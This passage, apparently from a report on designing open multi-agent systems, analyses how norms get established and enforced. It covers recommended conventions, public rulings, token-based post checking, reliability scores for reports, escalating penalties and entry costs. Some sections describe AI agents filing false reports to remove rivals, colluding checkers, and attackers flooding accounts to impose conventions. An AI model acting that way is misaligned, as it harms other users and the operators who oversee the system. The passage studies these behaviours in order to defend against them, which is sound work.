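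Anagnou and Salge propose a test that a designer could use afterwards. The designer removes the agents' means of rewarding and punishing each other and sees whether the behaviour disappears. If agents stop checking images, punishment was sustaining the norm, and the designer shouldn't withdraw the committed punishers unless other agents have taken over the punishing. If agents keep checking, either it has become a habit or they had some other reason to check all along.

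### Attackers can do the same

Anyone who can open enough accounts can add committed agents, not just the designer. Ashery and colleagues warn that attackers could use the same tipping points to impose their own conventions. For example, a group of sellers could have its agents always insist on payment in advance until buyers came to expect it.

A system is most vulnerable when it is new, because a handful of agents may be able to decide a convention that dozens would struggle to overturn later. In the experiments by Marchant and colleagues, the replacement convention survived after the committed agents had gone, so closing attackers' accounts once someone notices them may come too late.

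The designer's best protection is probably to establish good conventions early and, where possible, to choose ones the agents already lean towards. Making new accounts hard to get or slow to gain influence also helps, because an attacker needs to control a certain share of the population or of its best-connected positions.

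## Does it help to recommend norms or to publish rulings that agents are free to ignore?

Committed agents influence others by example, but a designer can also tell agents what to do, by publishing advice or ruling on which behaviour is wrong. For example, a notice on the posting site could ask everyone to quote prices in euros. Posting it takes almost no effort, and agents are free to ignore it.

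The notice can still work if it changes what agents expect of each other. An agent that quotes dollars gains by switching to euros once it expects more than half of its partners to quote euros. If it believes most agents have read the notice and will follow it, it should switch too, whatever it thinks of the designer. A notice about checking images for copyright has no such effect, because an agent that expects everyone else to check still gains 2 points by skipping the check.

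### Silk: recommendations at a road junction

Mashayekhi, Du and colleagues (2016), in *Silk*, tested recommendations in a simulated road junction where cars constantly arrive and leave. A central program called the generator sees the whole junction, while each car sees only a few nearby cells. Mashayekhi's dissertation, *Regulation of Open Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016), describes the procedure in full:

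1. The generator predicts where the cars will be at the next time step. If two of them would occupy the same cell, it creates a law against the move, and the cars can't break laws.
2. If cars on crossing roads are about to enter the middle of the junction together, the generator treats this as a conflict, even if they wouldn't collide. Unless it already has a norm for the situation, it creates one and recommends it to the cars.
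3. Each car in the conflict accepts the recommendation by stopping or rejects it by going.
4. Each car receives a payoff that depends on what the others did. It then moves its score for the choice it made a fifth of the way towards that payoff.
5. When a car leaves, it passes its scores on to newcomers travelling in the same direction, so they don't have to start from nothing.

At first the cars choose mostly at random, and they rely more on their scores as a situation recurs.

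Every car in the conflict receives the same recommendation, so it doesn't settle which car goes first. If they all accept it, no car moves, and if they all reject it, they enter the junction together. The cars have to learn for themselves which should yield.

Mashayekhi tried two sets of payoffs, called a moderate society and a selfish one. When only two cars are in conflict, both always receive the same payoff.

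| What the two cars do | Payoff to each, moderate society | Payoff to each, selfish society |
|---|---|---|
| Both go | −5 | −5 |
| North–south car goes, east–west car stops | 4 | 4 |
| East–west car goes, north–south car stops | 0.5 | 4 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 |

In the moderate society, north–south cars learned to go and east–west cars learned to yield. In the selfish society, the same norm formed in 502 of 1,000 runs and the opposite one in the other 498.

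These results show that a norm can form even though the cars keep changing and may reject the recommendation. They are much weaker evidence that advice can change an agent's mind. In the moderate society, both cars do best when the north–south car goes first, so the payoffs alone favour that norm. In the "selfish" society, a car that yields gets just as much as one that goes ahead. A car in either society gains nothing by departing from a norm that the others follow. The near-even split in the selfish society also suggests that the generator didn't steer the cars towards either norm.

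Cars took 25.70 time steps on average to get through the junction, compared with 27.75 under traffic lights that reacted to waiting cars, a saving of 7.4%. But east–west cars could face long waits, so Mashayekhi let the generator reverse the right of way for one step when cars had waited five steps. This brought the average down to 24.65, compared with 29.41 for traffic lights with a limit on how long they could stay green. The generator enforced the reversal as a law, so the extra improvement can't be attributed to advice.

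### What happens without the generator?

*Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues, 2020) describes a later design, called Cha, that removes the generator. The cars spot conflicts and create norms themselves, and they still pass their experience on to newcomers. When both roads were equally busy, north–south cars learned to go first in 508 of 1,000 runs and east–west cars in 492. The split was almost the same as in Silk's selfish society, so agents that can recognise conflicts themselves don't seem to need a central program to recommend a norm.

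Cha also appeared to be faster. With 30% more traffic on the north–south road, the average trip took 19.98 steps with Cha, 22.65 with Silk and 24.53 with traffic lights, compared with a minimum of 19. But this doesn't show that the generator slowed cars down, because the payoffs also differed. In Cha, a car that has waited longer loses more by stopping again, whereas Mashayekhi and colleagues fixed the payoff for stopping in Silk at zero, so cars in Cha had information about congestion that cars in Silk lacked. A better test would use the same payoffs in both designs and remove only the generator.

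Sensitivity to waiting also lets Cha replace a norm that no longer suits the traffic. The cars took about 25,000 steps to learn that the busier road should go first. When the other road became busier, they reversed the norm in about 6,000 steps.

The generator's commands may be more useful than its recommendations. Cha has no laws against collisions, and its cars collided often for about the first 20,000 steps. Cha replaces the generator's fairness rule with a form of guilt, which makes a car with the right of way gradually less willing to go if the car it is holding up has waited much longer. This reduced the number of cars delayed by six steps, the longest delay, from 650 to 425. But the guilt rule works only if every car runs it, which a designer can't ensure in an open system.

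Both designs also rely on departing agents to give honest advice. A car has no reason to mislead the next one, but a seller leaving the posting site might tell newcomers whatever helps its owner's other accounts.

Neither experiment tested a generator that recommended who should yield, but one would probably contribute more. In the selfish society, it could recommend that east–west cars always give way. Each car would gain by following this advice once it expected the others to follow it, and the cars might not need thousands of steps to settle on a norm.

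### Recommending norms that agents already enforce

Silk's generator creates new norms, but a newcomer to the posting site may care more about what the existing agents will punish it for. *Social norm recommendation for virtual agent societies* describes a service that works this out and recommends norms for the newcomer to follow.

After detecting a possible norm, the service calculates the share of violations that agents punish. If agents punish an action 5 of the 20 times it occurs, its punishment probability is 0.25. The service combines this probability with how often the action occurs to rate the norm's salience from very low to very high.

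It then compares the punishment probability with earlier values to find the norm's stage of life. The designer chooses two thresholds, such as 0.25 and 0.75. If the probability is rising, the norm is emerging below the first threshold, growing between the two, and maturing above the second. If the probability is falling, the norm is declining, or decaying once it drops below the first threshold. The service then uses this table:

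| Salience | Emerging | Growing | Maturing | Declining | Decaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Very high** | Follow | Follow | Follow | Follow | Follow |
| **High** | Follow | Follow | Follow | Follow | Ignore |
| **Low** | Follow | Follow | Follow | Ignore | Ignore |
| **Very low** | Ignore | Follow | Follow | Ignore | Ignore |

Suppose agents on the posting site complain about 40 of every 100 invitations that lack a closing date, up from 30 the month before. The norm of including a date is growing, so the service recommends it to newcomers. If the figure drops to 20 the next month, the norm is decaying, and the service recommends it only if its salience is very high.

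Advice about which norms to follow helps newcomers avoid punishment, but if many of them take it, a growing norm may spread faster and a decaying one may disappear sooner. The designer should therefore remove any harmful ones from the list of recommended norms before publishing it.

The experiments tested only the earlier stages of the service, using artificial sequences of actions and punishments. No agents received recommendations, so a designer can't use the results to estimate how many would follow them.

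### Central rulings, punishment by everyone

A designer can also publish rulings on what other agents have done, so that agents know whom to punish. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the political scientist Barry Weingast think that a legal order can rest on such rulings alone. In their model (*What is Law?*, 2012), a public body classifies actions as wrongful or not but cannot punish anyone. They show that collective punishment by ordinary members can be enough to deter wrongdoing.

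This result is interesting because it holds without a central enforcer and without people having a built-in preference for fairness or for obeying rules. Hadfield and Weingast argue that theories that start with such an enforcer or such a preference assume away part of what they need to explain. In their account, members punish offenders, for example by refusing to cooperate with them, because they expect others to join in.

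Suppose a seller on the posting site delivers late to its two regular buyers. Each buyer loses 1 point by boycotting the seller. The seller will improve only if both boycott it, and the improvement is worth 3 points to each buyer.

| | B boycotts | B keeps buying |
|---|---|---|
| **A boycotts** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **A keeps buying** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

Both buyers boycotting is an equilibrium, and so is neither boycotting. If A thinks B will join in with probability *p*, boycotting earns A 3*p* − 1 on average, so A should boycott if *p* is above one third.

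The buyers may disagree about what counts as late. If A draws the line at three days and B at a week, A can't expect B to act over a five-day delay. If the site published a ruling that anything over three days is late, each buyer would have a reason to expect the other to join a boycott, and the site wouldn't have to punish the seller itself.

The ruling has to be clear. In a 2010 version of their paper, Hadfield and Weingast found that law's ability to coordinate enforcement depends on classifying conduct unambiguously. If the site forbids only "unreasonable" delays, A may think there is just a one-in-four chance that B will see a five-day delay as a violation, so A will keep buying.

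The ruling also has to be public. If the site sends it privately to each buyer, buyers don't know whether the others have received it, and they may hold back as a result.

Rulings should also be general, so that buyers can predict how the body will treat new cases and whether it will protect them too. A buyer might join a boycott over a late delivery to another buyer because it expects help with its own complaints later. It has less reason to join if the site rules only on complaints from its biggest customers. Hadfield and Weingast argue that many features legal philosophers associate with law follow from this need to coordinate punishment.

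The weak point is that agents may not care whether joint punishment succeeds. In the example, each buyer knows that the boycott will fail if it doesn't join. But if there are 100 buyers and the boycott needs only 50, one buyer's choice rarely makes a difference, so each would rather leave the boycott to others. The same problem undermined punishment in Axelrod's game. An agent that expects to leave tomorrow has even less reason to help.

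Rulings should work best when agents benefit directly from acting on them. A buyer that learns a seller cheats has a selfish reason to avoid that seller, even if other buyers don't. But an agent that publishes infringing images mostly harms the copyright holder and the site, so other agents gain little by shunning that agent.

### Learning from other agents' punishments

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) tested whether agents can learn what their group punishes and then coordinate around it. In the first of two simulated games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green or blue berries. Each colour grows faster as its share of the field increases, so the group does best by planting a single colour. But half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half get twice as much from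 green. All the agents would also rather eat than plant.

Agents can punish each other with a beam that freezes its target for 25 time steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes the target for another 25 steps and takes away 10 points. Whenever an agent has a chance to punish another, all the agents learn what the situation was and whether the agent punished. Each agent uses this public record to train a program that predicts what the group will punish.

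The agents also have a built-in incentive to act on these predictions. Each receives a bonus for punishing behaviour it expects the group to punish, and a penalty twice as large for punishing anything else.

On average over 20 runs, one colour made up more than half of the berries when agents had this design, and these agents earned more than ordinary learning agents. The design also raised earnings over 10 runs of the second game, in which agents have to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The amount of punishment stayed about the same in the first game and rose in the second, so less punishment doesn't explain the improvement. The groups seem to have punished more consistently.

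In the second game, agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than agents with the full public record. A designer could therefore help by publishing a log of complaints and refusals to trade, even without ruling on any of them.

Some groups settled on blue berries as their norm, even though no agent preferred them, because the predictors reinforced whatever pattern appeared early. A public body that announced a colour at the start might have prevented this, but the experiment didn't include one.

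The norms could also decay after succeeding. Vinitsky and colleagues normally stopped training the predictors after a fixed time. When they let training continue in the second game, earnings rose sharply and then fell, possibly because once agents stop doing something that brings punishment, the predictors get no new examples of it and lose the ability to predict that the group will punish it. The metanorm in Axelrod's game had a similar weakness, since agents lost their reason to punish once violations became rare.

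### Working out whose rulings count

A newcomer to a group may find that several bodies issue rulings and that everybody ignores some of those bodies. *Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent running on the language model GPT-4 could tell which of them its group obeys.

One theory relies on a correlated equilibrium, in which agents act on a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and none gains by ignoring it while the others follow it. A public body can provide the signal for punishment, but only if agents know which body the others are following.

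In the experiment, the agent joins a farming village where one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The other villagers follow a fixed script and criticise anyone who harvests the wrong fruit. The agent predicts whether the villagers would criticise each action it is considering, and whether each chieftain would. Its normative module gives more weight to chieftains whose rulings match the villagers' criticism. A comparison agent doesn't have this module.

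In the first test, a single chieftain recommended apples, but the villagers ignored the advice and criticised anyone who followed it. The agent with the module still picked apples some of the time when there was only one other villager, but almost never when there were five. The comparison agent continued to pick many even with five. In the second test, the villagers obeyed one of several chieftains. The agent with the module chose the fruit that chieftain recommended at least 90% of the time in every version, whereas the comparison agent often failed to settle on it.

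Sarkar and colleagues ran each version only three times, so the exact percentages are uncertain. GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones may be able to work out whom a group follows without a special module. But the results suggest that a newcomer that learns from its peers will ignore the official rules if everyone else does, so a designer's ruling is unlikely to influence new arrivals if the existing agents have never acted on it.

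Neither this experiment nor the one with berries answers the objection that agents may not care about joint punishment. The villagers criticise because they are scripted to, and the berry planters receive a bonus for punishing with the group. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study the incentives to punish or comply in any depth. The experiments show that agents can learn whom to punish or what to avoid once others are willing to punish. The designer of the posting site may not be able to count on that willingness.

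### When agents gain by ignoring a ruling

A ruling can change behaviour without punishment if several outcomes are stable and agents only need to know which one to expect, as with currencies or the right of way at a junction. But agents who already use dollars may ignore a ruling in favour of another currency if they doubt that enough others will switch.

When agents gain by violating a norm, a ruling deters them only if they expect it to lead to a punishment larger than the gain. Suppose the site publishes the names of accounts that post infringing images, and a named account loses half a point each time another agent refuses to trade with it. An agent that gains 2 points by skipping a check does better to check only if it expects more than four refusals. If the site finds only half of the infringing images, the agent has to expect more than eight refusals each time it is named. If nobody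 refuses, skipping the check remains the better choice however the ruling is worded.

This may be why Moltbook's instruction not to promote cryptocurrency had so little effect on the share of such posts. The promoters presumably hoped to gain from them, and other agents hardly ever downvoted anything. A designer could look for penalties that other agents can impose with almost no effort, such as a setting that hides posts from named accounts. If agents won't use even those, the designer has to pay them to act on its rulings or impose the penalties itself.

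## Who will watch for violations, and what punishment works, when agents can leave?

A designer who imposes penalties has to find the violations first, and a busy site may not have the resources to check every post. Fines could pay for the checking, but an offender can leave without paying and return under a new name. *Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) presents a scheme that needs neither fines nor a monitoring budget. Agents spend tokens to post and earn them by catching other agents' bad posts. The tokens are worthless outside the site, but an agent without one can't post.

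### Earning the right to post

An agent pays one token to submit a post, and the site picks a checker at random from those who volunteer. If the post follows the norm, the site publishes it and the checker gets nothing. If the post breaks the norm, the site discards it and the checker gets a reward.

Suppose all violations are accidents and a share *b* of posts is bad. If the reward for finding a bad post is *r* tokens, a checker earns *b* × *r* tokens per check on average. One check should earn enough for one post, which is one token, so *b* × *r* = 1 and the reward is 1/*b*. If 5% of posts are bad, a checker finds one in every 20 checks on average, so the reward is 20 tokens.

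If the site collected the fees and paid the rewards itself, any reward other than 20 would change the number of tokens in circulation. With a reward of 30, the site would pay out 1.5 tokens for every one it collected. Agents would soon have plenty of tokens, and nobody would volunteer. With a reward of 10, agents would run out of tokens and be unable to post. A reward of 20 balances only on average, so a long run of good or bad posts could still cause the same problems.

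Alechina and colleagues therefore use the agents in place of the bank. The fee for a post goes to a random agent that isn't already at the maximum balance, and the 20-token reward comes from a random agent that has at least that many, so the total number of tokens never changes. The agent that pays the reward may be innocent, but because all agents have accidents at the same rate, each pays as much on average as it would if offenders paid. If offenders had to pay, an agent would need 21 tokens before it could post anything.

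The scheme also needs a steady supply of volunteers to check posts. Each agent volunteers whenever it has fewer than *k* tokens. A reserve keeps it from missing a chance to post, but each extra token is less useful because the agent will spend it later, while every check takes the same effort. If the average balance is slightly below *k*, at least one agent is always willing to check. When the population grows or shrinks, the site can multiply all balances by the same factor to restore the average.

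If the population is large enough and the agents are patient enough, there is a threshold *k* that an agent can gain at most a tiny amount by abandoning while the others keep to it. Agents who use this threshold check every post, and no violation gets through. Nobody checking anything is also an equilibrium, but the designer can publish the better threshold and ask agents to use it. This should work, because once enough agents follow the recommendation, the others gain almost nothing by ignoring it.

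Checking posts before publication is worthwhile only if bad posts do enough harm. Suppose a post is worth 1 to its author, checking it takes effort α, and a fraction *b* of posts are bad, each doing harm *C* if published. Without checks, the average harm per post is *bC*. With checks, the agents lose an average of *b* in discarded posts and α in effort per post. Checking is therefore better if *C* is above 1 + α/*b*. If α is 0.1 and 5% of posts are bad, checking is better only when a bad post does more than three times as much harm as a post is worth to its author.

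An offender can't escape the scheme by returning under a new name, because newcomers start with no tokens. To get some, they have to check posts or wait until the site happens to give them another agent's fee.

### When agents break the norm on purpose

An agent may deliberately break a norm because a bad post is worth more to it than a good one. Suppose a good post is worth 1 and a bad post is worth κ > 1 if the site publishes it.

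Alechina and colleagues prove that no equilibrium has perfect enforcement when checkers earn tokens only by finding bad posts. If checkers caught every bad post, no agent would submit one. Checkers would then earn nothing and stop checking, so agents could submit bad posts without being caught.

The site therefore leaves some posts unchecked, and decides which ones only after the agent has submitted them. If it checks a share *c* of posts, a bad post earns κ with probability 1 − *c* and nothing otherwise. An agent is indifferent between good and bad posts when

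(1 − *c*)κ = 1, so *c* = 1 − 1/κ

If a bad post is worth four times as much as a good one, the site has to check 75% of posts.

An indifferent agent could submit any number of bad posts, so the site also needs a way to control their number. The designer chooses a target share of bad posts, β\*, and pays 1/β\* tokens for each bad post caught. The site tracks the actual share β and checks posts with probability 1 − β\*/(βκ). With κ = 4 and a target of 5%, this gives the following rates.

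| Share of posts that are bad | Share of posts checked | Average value of submitting a bad post |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 50% | 2 |
| 5% | 75% | 1 |
| 10% | 87.5% | 0.5 |

Submitters gain by sending more bad posts when bad posts are rare, because checks become less frequent, and by sending fewer when they are common. At the target, 5% of submissions are bad and the site publishes a quarter of those, or 1.25% of all submissions. The designer can set the target as low as they like if the population is large and patient enough, but with a target of 1%, checkers find a bad post only once in 100 checks.

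The designer could perhaps keep checkers interested without real violations by submitting some bad posts as tests and paying checkers to find them. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that every post comes from an agent with something to gain.

A bigger weakness is that κ has to be similar for everyone. If bad posts are worth 10 to a few agents, checking 75% of posts still leaves those agents with an average of 2.5 per bad post, so they will submit only bad posts. The site would have to check 90% of posts to make them indifferent between good and bad posts.

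### Do the tokens keep circulating, and can agents cheat?

The proofs cover very large populations, so Alechina and colleagues simulated smaller ones. Agents had two tokens each on average and volunteered when they had fewer than five, and a fifth of posts were bad. With 1,000 agents, the share of agents at each balance stayed very close to the theory's prediction for a million rounds. With 100 agents, the largest deviation was about ten times as large, though possibly still tolerable. When every agent started with either no tokens or nearly the maximum, the balances approached the prediction after about five rounds per agent.

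Taking one token from each of five agents, instead of five from one, spared agents sudden large losses but left more of them with no tokens. These results show that the tokens keep circulating if agents follow the threshold rule. The simulated agents had to follow it, so the results don't show whether real agents would choose to.

The scheme also requires norms that forbid single actions, such as publishing a certain image, and a site that can hold each action back until somebody has checked it. Checkers have to be able to prove violations. They earn nothing without proof, which protects authors from false accusations and means that nobody needs to check the checkers. The scheme wouldn't work for a promise to deliver goods next week, because nobody can tell in advance whether the seller will keep it.

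Checkers could still let a friend's bad post through. If 50 of 1,000 agents collude and one of them submits a post, a randomly chosen checker has about a 4.9% chance of being another colluder. The site can require approval from three random checkers, which reduces the chance that all three are colluders to about 1 in 9,000. Colluders also gain nothing by submitting bad posts for each other to find, because the site is as likely to pick a colluder to pay the reward as to receive it.

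### When agents disagree about what counts as a violation

On Wikipedia, editors can disagree about whether an article is balanced, and nobody can prove who is right. In *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017) replace the single checker with a randomly chosen committee that votes. They assume that most members of the community share the same standards but each misjudges a contribution with some probability, such as 10%.

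A committee of ten is much more accurate than one member but takes ten times the work. The site can instead ask five members first, accept their verdict if at least four agree, and otherwise ask five more. In both versions, a committee of ten accepts a contribution only if at least six members approve. If members make mistakes independently, the error rates are as follows.

| Procedure | Average number of members | Bad contributions accepted | Good contributions rejected |
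|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| Ten members | 10 | 0.015% | 0.16% |
| Five members, then five more if needed | 5.4 | 0.056% | 0.17% |

The two-stage procedure takes about half the work of the ten-member committee and rejects only slightly more good contributions, but it accepts nearly four times as many bad ones. Alechina and colleagues put both kinds of error below 0.05% for both procedures, but under this voting rule only the committee's rate of accepting bad contributions is that low. Error rates would be higher if members tended to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they run the same software.

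Committee members also need a reason to read the contribution instead of guessing. Peer prediction pays people for judgements that nobody can verify, based on how each person's answer compares with the others'. If 5% of contributions are bad, each member's payment in tokens is roughly as follows.

| Member's vote | Committee accepts | Committee rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 0 | −1 |
| Unacceptable | −1 | +19 |

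Suppose for simplicity that the committee is always right. A member that votes "acceptable" without reading loses one token 5% of the time, or 0.05 tokens on average. One that always votes "unacceptable" gains slightly under 19 tokens 5% of the time and loses one token 95% of the time, so it loses a tiny amount on average. A member that reads carefully and votes honestly earns about 0.95 tokens on average.

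Honest voting is an equilibrium, but so is everyone voting "acceptable" every time, because a member that dissents alone loses a token. Alechina and colleagues expect members to vote honestly because most want the community to keep its standards. That is plausible for Wikipedia's editors, but less so for agents that only want tokens.

Deliberate violations are easier to deter here than in the earlier scheme because honest authors sometimes misjudge their own work, which gives the committee some bad work to find. Suppose authors judge their own contributions correctly with probability γ, and the committee rarely makes mistakes. Submitting something the author believes is good earns about γ. Submitting something the author believes is bad earns κ only if the author is wrong, so it earns (1 − γ)κ on average. If κ is 4, honesty earns more when authors are right more than 80% of the time.

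But the author pays the committee's rewards. If all ten members reject a contribution, the author owes about 190 tokens. An author must be able to cover this before submitting anything, so the scheme in effect requires a large deposit. This could exclude many newcomers, though the amount owed is smaller if bad contributions are more common or the committee is smaller.

### False reports and spiteful punishment

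Many sites let any agent report any other, which gives agents a way to harm their rivals. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) simulated language-model agents that competed as marketers on social media, as chatbots, or as fishing businesses sharing a lake. Half of the agents were bad actors. In one version, the bad actors were models trained on bad advice and insecure code, but not on anything to do with reporting.

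At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent. The bad actors filed many false reports in the marketing and chatbot simulations, and good agents were removed almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, their reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a marketer benefits from the removal of any competitor, while a fishing business benefits most from the removal of one that overfishes.

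Their most consistent remedy gives each agent a reliability score:

reliability = (2 + valid reports) ÷ (3 + valid reports + penalties for false reports)

An agent's first false report carries a penalty of *k*, its second 2*k*, its third 3*k*, and so on. With *k* = 3, a new agent's reliability falls from 0.67 to 0.33 after one false report and to 0.17 after two. The site adds up the reliability of everyone who reports the same agent, and has a small language model check the case once the total reaches 0.67. A newcomer can trigger a check alone, but an agent that has filed a false report needs support from others. Because the penalties grow, an agent can't keep its influence by mixing in some honest reports.

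Ye and Steinhardt compared five methods in 12 settings, and this one came first or second in 11. Removing any agent whose report failed the check worked better against agents explicitly told to abuse the reporting system. But in one chatbot setting it did worse than removing agents at random, partly because it punished honest mistakes as harshly as lies.

The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, and removed agents couldn't return. In an open system, an agent whose reliability has dropped to 0.17 can open a new account and start again at 0.67. Starting newcomers at a lower score would make this less attractive, but the site would then ignore more of their honest reports.

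Agents can also punish real violations too harshly, out of spite or because they take the norm more seriously than everyone else does. Haynes and colleagues point out that fear of excessive punishment may keep agents away from a marketplace where accidental violations are possible. They describe two remedies:

- Casari and Luini studied a rule that a punishment takes effect only if a second agent agrees to it. One spiteful agent can then do nothing alone, but an owner with two accounts can supply both votes.
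- Faillo and colleagues let agents punish only those that contribute less than they do. This stops offenders from retaliating against the agents that punished them. On the posting site, however, a newcomer that had contributed nothing would have no way to act against an abusive agent with a long record of useful posts.

### How severe should a punishment be?

A fixed penalty is the same for an agent that made one mistake as for one that breaks the norm every day. Escalating penalties start small, in case the first violation was an accident, and grow if the agent keeps breaking the norm.

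Raising the fine for a second violation isn't always best, though. Haynes and colleagues describe a model by Emons in which agents who choose to be criminals break the norm twice, while honest agents sometimes break it by accident. If the gain from crime is small, the first fine should be the larger one. A criminal is more likely to be caught once than twice, so a large second fine rarely applies. For example, if the authorities detect one violation in ten, they catch a criminal exactly once 18% of the time and twice only 1% of the time.

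If crime is profitable, the second fine should be larger than the first. A heavy first fine would make honesty less attractive, because an honest agent that had already paid it for an accident would have little more to lose by offending again. Miceli and Bucci add that a bad reputation reduces what an offender can earn honestly, so a stronger deterrent is needed the next time.

In an open system, a penalty can't take more from an agent than its account is worth, because the agent can abandon the account. If penalties double from 2 points to 4, 8 and 16, and having to build up a replacement account is as bad as losing 10 points, the agent will leave rather than accept the fourth penalty. It can then offend again with a clean record.

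A designer can still limit the damage that an account does before its owner abandons it. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a design for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, starts with warnings and escalates to rate limits, loss of privileges and then a ban. Deterrence alone isn't enough for these agents, because they may not remember earlier penalties and lose little when others disapprove. A rate limit works even if the agent has forgotten why it was imposed. For more severe penalties, the system also notifies the agent's operator, who can pause the agent and fix the fault.

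*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) also lists reducing a learning agent's reward. This could change behaviour more directly, but the designer of an open system usually has no access to an agent's training. The designer can restrict what the agent does on the site without that access. The paper suggests tightening restrictions when the evidence of a violation is stronger and when an agent repeats it. On the posting site, one disputed complaint might reduce an account's daily limit, while several proven violations would close the account.

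### Changing punishments while the system runs

The designer may not know in advance how large a penalty has to be. Villatoro and colleagues proposed raising it slightly when the number of violators is growing and above a tolerated level, and otherwise lowering it. Haynes and colleagues report that this established a norm with less punishment than a fixed penalty did. But if almost everyone complies, the penalty falls, and the few persistent offenders can break the norm for only a small penalty.

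Mahmoud and colleagues adjusted the penalty to each offender's recent record and ignored older violations. This needed less punishment than a fixed penalty, but it works only if the offender keeps the same identity.

A penalty may have no effect until it crosses a threshold. *Runtime Revision of Norms and Sanctions based on Agent Preferences* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2019) gives an example in which 10% of agents will pay nothing to break a norm, 60% will pay up to 2, and 30% up to 3. An agent has a reason to break the norm if the penalty is no more than it is willing to pay.

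| Penalty | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with a reason to break the norm | 100% | 90% | 90% | 30% | 0% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 has no effect, but raising it from 2 to 3 removes most agents' motive to violate the norm. A designer who stopped after the first increase might wrongly conclude that penalties don't work.

Dell'Anna and colleagues check whether more compliance helps instead of assuming it always does. Their program monitors simulated cars on a ring road and estimates how often traffic flows well when cars obey the speed limit and when they break it, given how busy the road is and whether something is blocking it. Better flow when cars obey is a reason to raise the penalty, and worse flow is a reason to lower it. In the simulations, this approach found suitable penalties faster than methods that ignored the traffic data.

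The program needs a rough estimate of the largest penalty each type of agent would accept to break the norm. The designer of the posting site could get this by trying different penalties in different communities, as long as agents didn't behave well during the trial just to keep future penalties low.

When agents obey a norm and the system still works badly, the norm itself may need to change. In *Data-Driven Revision of Conditional Norms in Multi-Agent Systems*, Dell'Anna, Alechina and colleagues use records of agents' behaviour to revise the prohibitions instead of the penalties. On the posting site, for example, a designer might find that a ban on repeated posts also blocks useful price updates, and narrow the ban to identical posts made within an hour of each other.

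## What can a community do at its entrance?

A site with free accounts can't punish agents very hard, because they can abandon their accounts and open new ones. The designer can change this by making accounts harder to replace, since the designer decides who gets one and on what terms.

### Why free names are costly

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) shows what a community loses when its members can change their names at will. In its model, agents meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done. After every round, some agents leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive.

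If names are permanent, agents can sustain cooperation by cheating anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. Breaking the rules then gains an agent 1 point now but loses it 2 in the next round. If agents can change names freely, a rule-breaker can return in the next round as a newcomer, and the others will cooperate with it again.

The community could threaten to stop cooperating altogether as soon as anybody cheats. This works in theory, but a single vandal or typing mistake would end all cooperation.

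A sturdier solution is to let established agents sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway. Suppose 10% of agents leave after each round. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, established agents then have to cheat the newcomers they meet about 58% of the time to deter agents from cheating and changing their names. A newcomer averages slightly less than 0 points in its first round, while an established agent averages about 1.06. An agent that cheats and changes its name gains 1 point but scores about 1.1 less in the next round if it is still there. Since there is a 10% chance that it will have left, its expected loss is also about 1 point, and it just breaks even.

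With these dues, the average payoff is about 0.95 instead of 1. The loss falls on newcomers, most of whom have never cheated anyone, and it grows with turnover, reaching about 0.11 if 20% of agents leave each round. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does substantially better in a large population where mistakes happen. If agents can freely take new names, honest newcomers have to bear some loss, because nobody can tell them apart from cheats who have come back.

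People had already worked this out in practice. On eBay around 2000, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before sending the goods, but send them to an established buyer straight away. In the token scheme for the posting site, newcomers usually have to do some checking before they can post, which is also a form of dues.

### How high should an entry cost be?

The designer can also charge for accounts. Suppose an agent gains 2 points each time it publishes an image without checking the copyright. The site catches one violation in ten and closes the account, so an account lasts for ten violations on average and earns the agent 20 points. The agent can repeat this forever if new accounts are free, but if each one costs 25 points, it loses an average of 5 points per account.

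Any entry cost above 20 makes cheating and rejoining unprofitable here. If the site caught half of all violations, any entry cost above 4 would be enough, so better monitoring allows a lower entry cost.

Honest agents have to pay the fee too. An agent that earns 1 point per post needs 25 posts to recover a fee of 25, so one that wants to publish only five invitations to tender will stay away. A deposit that the site returns to agents who leave with a clean record would cost honest agents much less. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees because somebody has to decide who forfeits a deposit, and many online communities had no authority that everyone trusted. The posting site has an owner who can make that decision, so a deposit probably suits it better if agents can appeal.

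Neither a fee nor a deposit works well if some owners are much richer than others. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, the same sum matters 100 times as much to poor agents as to wealthy ones. If 10% of agents leave each round, a fee high enough to stop a wealthy agent from cheating for 1 point would cost a poor agent more than about 111 points. A poor agent earns only about 10 points during its whole stay, so it won't join.

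Their preferred solution is a name that each person can get only once in each community. An issuer checks the applicant's identity and certifies the name. The applicant can hide the name from the issuer by using a blind signature, which works like signing a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Anyone can still join under an ordinary name, but the other members will refuse to cooperate with them. Newcomers with certified names don't need to pay dues, because they can't shed a bad reputation.

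For software agents, the issuer would have to count owners instead of agents, since one owner can start a thousand agents in minutes. An owner could still borrow or buy other people's identities, though getting each one takes some effort.

### What can identify somebody else's agent?

Most crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) send a name such as "GPTBot" with each request. Anyone can send that name, so it doesn't prove who sent the request.

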